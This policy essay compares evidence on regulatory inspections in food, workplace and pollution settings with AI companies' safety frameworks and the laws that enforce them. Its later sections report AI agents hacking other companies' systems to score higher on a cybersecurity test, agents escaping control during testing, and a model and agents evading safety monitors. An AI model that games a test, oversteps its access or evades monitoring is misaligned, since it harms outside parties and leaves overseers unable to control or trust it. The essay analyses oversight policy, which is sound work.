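Regulators can escalate penalties as well as inspect more often. In American air pollution control, a violation now can mean higher fines for later ones. According to Makofske, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, estimated that this system reduces pollution substantially. The result supports treating repeat offenders more harshly, as in the two-group scheme that Friesen analysed, but it doesn't show how often inspectors need to visit them.

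Firms may not respond to a threat of more inspections until an inspector arrives. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations*, describes a small randomised experiment in Norway. Telling firms that the regulator would inspect them more often had no detectable effect on their compliance, but an on-site inspection improved it afterwards. Inspectors also found more violations on site than firms reported in their own audits. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest response to the announcement, but it suggests that regulators should not rely on warning letters in place of inspections.

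### What advance notice does

The best evidence on the effect of surprise comes from Maricopa County, which weakened some of its inspections in May 2020. It began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call, which it had to schedule in advance. Inspectors still arrived unannounced at most other food establishments. Makofske compared 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

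The study first looked at five kinds of violation that inspectors detect with a thermometer or a chemical test strip, such as food that is too warm. Staff had to show the readings on camera, so the inspector could see a failed test about as well as in person. Video inspections found 53 percent fewer of these violations than otherwise expected. When unannounced visits resumed, the number returned to its old level.

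Staff were probably fixing problems shortly before the call. Most of the drop appeared at the first video inspection, before staff could have learned better habits from taking the readings themselves. But staff holding the camera partly control what the inspector sees, so part of the drop may come from hiding problems.

The kitchens also seem to have become less careful between inspections. Inspectors found 39 percent fewer violations in total by video than before the change. On their first unannounced visit afterward, they found 25 percent more than before the change, or about one extra violation for every six visits. By the second unannounced visit in a row, a count weighted by severity was close to its original level. The threat of another surprise visit appears to have restored standards quickly.

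The pandemic complicates this result because hospitals and nursing homes were under great strain, and their kitchens might have got worse under any inspection system. Makofske found no significant change at these places in the first month of the pandemic, but staff shortages could have worsened later. Inspectors may also have looked more carefully on their first visit after a long absence. The recovery by the next visit fits the deterrence explanation, but it would also fit an unusually strict first visit.

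Much shorter notice has a smaller effect. In Los Angeles, inspectors often visit several food businesses in the same hotel or shopping centre on one day, so most of them can know in advance that the inspector is coming. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found that inspectors recorded 7.75 percent more violations, and 16.3 percent more of the most serious ones, on days when they visited only one business in the building than on days when they visited several. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, found that in similar buildings in Las Vegas, inspectors recorded more violations at a business when it was the first one inspected.

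Advance warning explains the difference in Las Vegas better than tired inspectors do, though tiredness could produce some of the same pattern. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018), inspectors tend to rush when they work late, so a business inspected last might look cleaner than it is. But the difference came mainly from violations that staff can correct quickly. Tired inspectors would probably also have missed problems that take longer to fix, such as damaged floors.

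People also used to phone American mines to warn that inspectors were on their way, so Congress banned advance notice in the 1977 mine safety law (Doran and Lopez, 2022, *What qualifies as ‘advance notice’ under the Mine Act?*). The risk from a warning is greatest in a large underground mine, where an inspector may take a long time to reach the people working there.

Inspectors who come unannounced also waste some visits. Almost one in three of the domestic inspections that the FDA counted towards its targets was only an attempt, often because the plant was closed that day or had gone out of business. The share was under 2 percent for foreign plants, which the FDA usually warns before it comes. But officials say that many of the failed visits help them remove closed plants from their list, so fewer are wasted than this comparison suggests. The FDA could avoid some wasted trips by checking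 beforehand whether a plant is still in business, without revealing the date of a visit.

### How closely inspectors look

Regulators can also find more violations without making more visits. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors handheld devices that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. Jin and Lee, in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, found that inspectors then detected 11 percent more violations. Restaurants may have gradually become more careful in response, but the evidence for that is weaker.

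Changing the inspector helps too. In another study of Florida restaurants, Jin and Lee found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than inspectors making a second visit. They think new inspectors pay closer attention. An inspector who knows a business may look only at its usual problems, or may not want to upset the owner.

Some of the drop in OSHA violations between first and second visits could come from inspectors looking less closely the second time, which is another reason to doubt that firms improve as much after a first inspection as the records suggest. The effect is probably smaller at OSHA than in Florida, because years can pass between OSHA visits and a different inspector may come.

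A regulator that improves its inspections also has to interpret the results carefully. Inspectors with a better checklist may find 11 percent more violations even if safety hasn't changed. In Hamilton, by contrast, critical infractions per visit across the high-risk premises fell by half in a year, from 0.36 in 2005 to 0.18 in 2006, even though most premises in the trial received the usual three visits. Restaurants might have improved that quickly, but inspectors might also have changed what they counted as critical.

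### How much inspection is enough

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly standards slip and how easily a firm can hide the problem. For American factories that still expect inspectors, a visit every few years may preserve most of the improvement from the first one, since violations rose only about 15 percent over five years without a visit. Restaurants seem to need at least one visit a year, possibly because a kitchen's safety depends mostly on what its staff do on each shift, while a factory's depends partly on its equipment.

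The evidence for prioritizing first visits also comes mainly from manufacturing. In construction, Weil found a much smaller drop in violations after the first inspection. A first visit can teach a factory manager which machines need guards, but a builder's crews and hazards change from one project to the next. A regulator of construction firms may therefore need to keep returning, even to firms that did well last time.

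The point at which extra visits stop helping depends on the setting. In Short and Toffel's study, self-audits clearly improved compliance only at plants with at least two inspections in two years. In Hamilton, a fourth restaurant visit in one year made no detectable difference. These results are compatible, because the restaurants were already visited about three times as often as the least-visited of those plants. An extra visit could help a lot at a factory that hasn't been inspected for ten years, even though it would probably do little at a restaurant in Hamilton.

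Safety work that has to be repeated is harder to sustain with occasional visits, especially if the firm knows when they will happen. Continuous sensors can help if someone punishes the violations they record, and they seem to have helped at American coal plants during the shutdown. If no sensor can measure the danger, unannounced checks are the best-supported alternative, though the evidence for them comes mostly from food businesses, where an inspector can see most of the site in one visit.

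Even constant inspection may achieve little if firms face few consequences for failing, as the rise in *Salmonella* at chicken plants after 2001 suggests. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants may be more effective because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. Researchers can't easily measure how much their constant presence adds, since the United States has no comparable nuclear plants without resident inspectors.

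## How AI companies have kept, changed and broken their safety frameworks

AI companies have worked under their own safety frameworks since 2023, with no inspectors to enforce them. Their record shows which promises they kept as their models became more capable and the promises became harder to keep. It can't show what happens when inspection stops, because no one withdrew inspection from these companies.

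### Promises kept

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required stronger protections, called ASL-3, once a model could significantly help people make weapons such as bioweapons. Anthropic activated them in May 2025. They include classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous requests) and security controls that make the model's weights harder to steal. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's later changes to the policy but accepts that the company put ASL-3 into practice.

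Anthropic had also just made this promise slightly easier to keep. On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The previous text had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

In the log, Anthropic also admits to some breaches in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could make a model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The weaker tests could have mattered much more than the short delay, and outsiders would probably not have known about them if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them.

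Companies have a mixed record of keeping their simplest promise, to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, at least eight of the twenty companies that made that promise at the Seoul summit or later had not published one that METR counted. Still, no company had a framework before September 2023.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the clearest case of a company keeping a demanding promise. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model, Astra. Its Preparedness Framework requires protections for models rated Critical during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until those protections were in place. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many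 of the computing jobs involving Astra stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The company's new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, mainly in response to an accident. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, two other AI companies, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training in which its models can use tools, but before the accident it had not monitored all of it.

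OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that the company's safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The episode is good evidence that a framework can cause a costly delay, but weaker evidence that the delay was long enough, because OpenAI made that judgement itself.

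### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The largest rewrite came in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and removed a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, which was in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic would have had to pause if its protections fell behind its models.

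Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping the promise. The first was that one company's pause might not make the world safer, because less careful rivals could take the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, repeats this argument but adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped the promise because of a problem it expected but had not yet faced.

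The second reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because the company might have to stop work if a model did cross one. In Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach that finding, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

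The new policy keeps the ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do. But some stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic aims to follow if its competitors do. From 2024, the old policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong protections, which it could weaken if others did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones that it may strengthen.

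In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". At first the policy required outside review only when a report was heavily redacted and covered an extremely capable model. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewer.

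Anthropic has kept several of these newer promises. It published a *Risk Report* in August 2026. By April it had met two fairly easy roadmap goals, which were to launch some security research projects and to finish an internal report. A harder goal was to build an internal method of breaking its own safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goals and graded the results, so these successes are better evidence of its effort than of whether the goals were ambitious enough.

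### Whether an honest retreat is better

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have left the promise in place and paused, which Anthropic thought would lose it its influence on safety. It could have left the promise in place and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could admit that it would not pause, which they think is better than leaving in place a promise it would not honour.

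This argument depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause under the old policy. Williams and Freund think a pause was unlikely, but they accept that the promise made releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. If the old wording made even a short delay more likely, removing it did real harm. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

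Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to be open but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If people joined or supported Anthropic for that reason, the company benefited from a promise it later withdrew. This criticism is compatible with GovAI's view, because openly changing a policy can be the best option left to a company that has promised too much.

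Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could fully replace one of its entry-level researchers, the company had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks. On 10 February 2026 it said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The new policy removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic may have done this to escape an obligation it was about to face, or because the test no longer gave a clear answer. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised at an earlier launch, so it did not avoid the subject altogether.

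### A delay without a promise

The new policy's remaining threshold for AI research is met when AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's overall progress.

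Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it lacked the protections required at a threshold like this. The new policy mainly required it to pursue its roadmap goals and publish its findings. But on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment (getting them to behave as intended). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security work.

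Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks, because it continued its smaller research projects and expected to recover some of the time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Even so, the delay is evidence that a company may slow down without a binding promise.

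The delay does not show that Anthropic would have done the same without outside pressure. Eleven days before the announcement, on the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters. A coalition of critics had declared that it was not a safe company. Its shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement, so investors may not have seen the delay as a loss, though share prices move for many reasons. Like the large chemical companies that did more than the law required after Bhopal, Anthropic may have been protecting its reputation as well as acting on its beliefs.

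### What the other frameworks promise

OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025. Before then, it had said it would not release any model rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The change for "high risk" models is smaller than it sounds, because the old ratings already took a model's protections into account. The change for "critical risk" models is more important, because it can lower OpenAI's standard to that of its least careful competitor.

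The rewrite also made some requirements clearer. OpenAI must protect a model with High abilities before release, and one with Critical abilities during development, a rule that slowed its work on Astra. An early outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure more sensible than before. But it said the framework wasn't "much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its protections would work.

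Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree about whether a safety framework should cover manipulation and persuasion by AI. Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, in the excerpts METR collected in December 2025, cover harmful manipulation as well as misuse, AI research and misaligned models. OpenAI dropped its similar category, persuasion, when it rewrote its framework in April 2025, and said it would handle the risk through its terms of service and monitoring.

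Meta made the most direct promise of the three, saying it would "stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. But Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. A company can therefore have a strict rule about stopping but define the danger so that the rule rarely applies.

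### Three alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has accused three companies of breaking their frameworks. Gallagher describes the cases in an article for the group.

The accusation against OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026 and treated as its first with High ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says this rating required safeguards against the model acting against instructions, and that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI replied that the requirement was worded ambiguously and was meant to apply only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure.

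Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. The outside analysis of OpenAI's 2025 rewrite, written long before the dispute, supports them because it described a cybersecurity rating as enough to trigger these safeguards. OpenAI therefore probably breached the text, though it may sincerely have meant something else.

Google's case is less clear. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on a problem. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new safety tests after a "material increase in performance". Google first said that the existing tests applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It later said it had run additional tests and found the model safe to launch.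 A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which made the Midas Project suspect that Deep Think had been running on that newer model.

Part of the jump in the score could have come from the extra thinking time. If Google ran the additional tests before the launch, it may not have broken any promise to test, even though users could not see the results for a week. An inspector could have settled the question by asking for the dates of the tests and the name of the underlying model.

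xAI's case involves a number, which makes it easier to judge. In August 2025 the company published a full framework, six months after its deadline. It said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Unless the framework contained that exception, this looks like a plain breach.

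A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The threshold may have pushed xAI to make the model more honest, or xAI may have improved its score without making it more honest. In Gujarat, auditors reported far too many pollution readings just below the legal limit, and re-measurement exposed the false readings. A single score can't reveal such a pattern, but someone outside xAI could repeat the test.

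These three cases do not show how often companies break their promises, because the Midas Project looks for failures and does not count kept promises. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher also cites, found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks were still limited.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. They used public documents, research and a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold.

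The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are known for similar concerns. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also notes that four companies did not answer the survey. All four received a D− or an F. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or companies that do little on safety may be less willing to answer. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

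The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades because readers can check much of it against the published policies. The grades measure how good a company's practices are by the panel's standards, not whether the company keeps its promises. A company that missed several promises in a demanding framework could still get a higher grade than one that kept every promise in a weak framework.

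The grades are also a poor measure of decline. Among the eight companies the institute had graded the previous winter, four grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. But the new edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so a grade could fall even if a company had not changed. The reviewers' individual marks are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed.

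### Why the promises changed

There are at least four plausible explanations for these changes, and each would leave a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | What it would lead you to expect |
|---|---|
| No inspection | Effort slips mainly where outsiders can't see it |
| Competition | Companies drop promises that could delay them, and make others depend on rivals |
| Unworkable thresholds | Companies revise rules when tests stop giving clear answers |
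| Learning | Companies tighten some rules and loosen others as they find mistakes |

Competition is the explanation that best fits companies' retreat from their promises to pause. Four competing companies weakened the promise most likely to slow them down, while Anthropic kept protections it had already built. Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the delay. Because they made this prediction in advance, it is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards.

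However, competition is also a convenient excuse, since it puts the blame on other companies. Mowshowitz says Anthropic was arguably in the lead when it gave up its promise. Competition also doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays later in 2026, and it can sometimes raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. He is a chief executive describing his own strategy, but other companies did publish frameworks after Anthropic's.

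Unworkable thresholds explain some details of the changes. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that its model could replace a junior researcher, and OpenAI could not reliably measure how independently its models could work over long tasks. An inspector would have had the same difficulties. But uncertainty doesn't explain why a company would weaken its rule. It could instead have assumed that the model was dangerous until tests showed otherwise, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra was critical.

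Anthropic's two decisions about AI research also fit Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff. In February, when crossing the threshold would have brought a heavy obligation, Anthropic found that its model had not crossed it. In November, under a policy with lighter consequences, it declared a more demanding threshold met. But its research had sped up in the meantime, so the lighter consequences may have made little difference to the November decision.

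Learning explains many of the smaller changes. Anthropic clarified vague definitions and gave its trust more control over outside reviews, while OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. But the index found that all four companies had loosened their promises to pause, and if they were only learning, you would expect at least one to have made its promise stricter.

Inspections were absent from the start, so their absence can't by itself explain these changes, but it could have made the promises easier to abandon. In the earlier model of safety effort, the chance of a violation is c/(m·f + h), where c is the cost of effort, m·f the expected penalty from inspections and h the firm's other losses from a violation. Suppose h is 100 and competition raises c from 20 to 80. Without inspections, the chance of a violation rises from 20 to 80 percent. With inspections that add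 an expected penalty of 300, it rises only from 5 to 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how competition could cause the changes and a lack of inspection could make them more damaging.

Anthropic has said that for the whole industry to pause, each company would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped, because training is easy to hide and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). If this is right, some of what companies call a competition problem is also an inspection problem, because a company that could check its rivals would have less reason to fear falling behind.

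Declines in safety work that outsiders can't see are the hardest to test for. The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's early tests show that hidden weaknesses existed, but not that either company had once done better. The public knows about both mainly because the companies disclosed them, and the case against GPT-5.3-Codex relies on a passage in OpenAI's safety report. A company that published less might therefore appear to have a better record, much as a factory that leaves injuries out of its log can appear safer than one that records every accident.

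## What inspection AI companies face now, and what the evidence suggests they need

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine AI companies that break their own safety frameworks, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). But the law relies mainly on what companies report about themselves.

### What California can check

SB 53 places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to publish a framework, follow it and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The company must also assess the dangers of models it uses internally and send a confidential summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule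 it chooses.

SB 53 doesn't give officials the power to inspect a company by entering its offices, testing its models or demanding its test logs. A company's framework must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for their use and lets the company choose them. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they have to keep the full version for five years.

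Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one draft would have required audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

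When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died or was injured, so under the narrower definition the rule on losing control of a model did not apply. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A month later OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, when it asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

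SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees who work on serious risks for reporting violations to the state's Attorney General. Their tips may be the most likely way for the state to discover a hidden breach. But the final law doesn't cover contractors, and employees can report only what they happen to see.

### What a subpoena found

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can demand records in an investigation. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September 2026 while investigating the Hugging Face hack (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

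On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, or OpenAI may not have finished looking into them. But if the allegation is true, the gap is still some of the best evidence that voluntary disclosure by AI companies leaves a lot out.

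OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the hack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The suit alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses generally, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order to change OpenAI's practices. Giving up those profits and complying with the order could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53.

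A subpoena is a weak substitute for routine inspection, though, because it usually comes after something has gone wrong. If OpenAI's agents had never broken into another company, Bonta would have had much less reason to ask for the records. A company that expects to avoid a public accident can still expect that no one will inspect it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws that resemble California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

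The European Union has much stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model's source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

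These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how often the AI Office will use them. The Act lets the AI Office test models but doesn't require it to test each one. The Act's section on general-purpose models gives it access to models and documents, but not to company offices.

Most companies deal with the Act through a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. They are also supposed to use independent outside evaluators, but they choose the evaluators themselves and can go without if they search and find nobody qualified.

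### Anthropic's second framework

A company can also make a legal duty easier to meet by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. An inspector who checked only whether Anthropic followed that framework would therefore have had no violation to report when the company dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to pause.

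Anthropic may not have been trying to escape scrutiny, since any company would be reluctant to put its most ambitious goals in a document that exposes it to fines. But this is a weakness in the law, which penalises companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones. Stricter inspection could give companies even more reason to promise little. To avoid that, a law would need to set some minimum standards as well as require inspections.

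### Reviews by invitation

Some companies have let outsiders examine them much more closely than the law requires. Anthropic gave METR internal data for an assessment published in November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated this acceleration.

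METR was willing to criticise the company that had given it access, unlike the auditor who rated the Peanut Corporation's plant "superior". But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought the evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic for future access.

A review of OpenAI also found gaps. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, describes a three-week test by one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid the company's monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such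 runs for its most capable models.

These reviews show that outsiders can find important problems in a few weeks if they have good access. They are weaker evidence about AI companies in general, because a company with more to hide is less likely to invite reviewers. Invited reviewers also can't arrive unannounced.

### Why a million-dollar fine is too small

Suppose an AI company with annualised revenue of $50 billion is deciding whether to spend two more weeks testing a new model before release. It takes in about $960 million a week, or $1 million roughly every ten and a half minutes.

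The delay would cost much less than two weeks' revenue, because the company would still be selling its older models. If it lost 2 percent of its revenue for those weeks, the cost would be about $38 million. A company that cared only about fines would skip the tests unless

(chance of being caught) × (penalty) > $38 million.

Treating the skipped tests as one violation gives these results:

| Maximum penalty | Chance of being caught needed to deter the company |
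|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | Not enough even if detection is certain |
| $3 million (New York, repeat violation) | Not enough even if detection is certain |
| $10 million (earlier version of SB 53) | Not enough even if detection is certain |
| $1.5 billion (EU, 3 percent of $50 billion) | About 3% |

The 2 percent figure is a guess, but the result for California hardly depends on it. A $1 million fine is about 0.05 percent of two weeks' revenue, so it would deter the company only if the delay cost less than that. Sending inspectors to enforce SB 53 would therefore add little deterrence through fines alone. Large fines also need inspection to work. If the chance of being caught were 1 percent, the expected penalty would be only $15 million even at the EU's maximum fine, and a real fine would probably be lower.

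Fines can deter firms more than their size suggests. At American paper mills, fines averaging $48,000 cut violations across a whole state. A finding that an AI company had broken its framework could also put off customers, investors and recruits, and California might count several violations in one episode. But paper mills could often avoid a violation by running equipment they already had, whereas an AI company might have to give up weeks of its lead over rivals. The more a company gains by skipping a test, the less the symbolic value of a small fine will deter it.

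Legislators could make fines proportional to revenue, as the EU has. They could also let a regulator hold back a model until the company has finished its tests. A hold takes away most of the gain from skipping tests, so the regulator doesn't need to work out how much a delay would cost the company. At the same 2 percent, a six-week hold would cost about $115 million. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar power to suspend a food plant's registration.

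### What carries over from factories and kitchens

Nobody has tested different inspection rates on AI companies, so any recommendation has to rely on evidence from other industries. The comparison is closest for model testing, because a company has to test each new model, just as a food plant has to check each batch, and can save time by doing it badly. The evidence from coal plants and food businesses suggests that this kind of effort can slip quickly when an inspection is unlikely, which is a reason to inspect often.

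Inspectors could check some security measures less often. Once a company has moved its models to better protected computers, it has little reason to move them back. But monitoring uses computing power every day, so a company that is short of it could save a lot by turning some monitoring off, much as a power plant can save electricity by turning off its precipitator.

Frontier AI companies are easier to inspect because there are so few of them. OSHA has to choose among millions of workplaces, but an AI regulator could keep staff at every one of these companies all year. News of a penalty would also reach every competitor within hours. But researchers would struggle to learn what works, because with only a dozen companies they couldn't expect a clear result from a lottery like OSHA's.

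Press attention reduces the need for inspection where outsiders can see what a company does. Reporters and campaigners notice when a company deletes a promise or releases a model without a safety report. They can't see whether it ran a test properly or left a monitor switched off, so inspectors would do best to spend their time checking tests and monitors.

AI models also change much faster than factories do. Suppose a company replaces its main model every four months. An inspector who comes once a year and examines the current model will see only one in three. The five years over which OSHA violations rose by 15 percent would cover about 15 models. So the slow decline in compliance at factories is a poor reason to think rare visits would be enough for AI.

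Rare but catastrophic harm is another reason for earlier and closer checks. OSHA can compare injury rates and send inspectors where they are high, but an AI company might have no serious accidents for years while taking large risks. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A company may be unable to pay for harm on that scale, and no fine would undo it. Records of near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test, are the closest substitute for injury records, but they are useful only if complete. The gap between 80 and 27 suggests that public lists may be as incomplete as some firms' injury records.

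A shortage of skilled inspectors limits what more visits could achieve, because a visit deters neglect only if the inspector has a reasonable chance of finding it. Many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that make them. A model that can do thousands of different tasks is also harder to audit than a beef patty that has to reach one temperature. A few skilled teams with plenty of time at each company would therefore probably work better than frequent visits by generalists.

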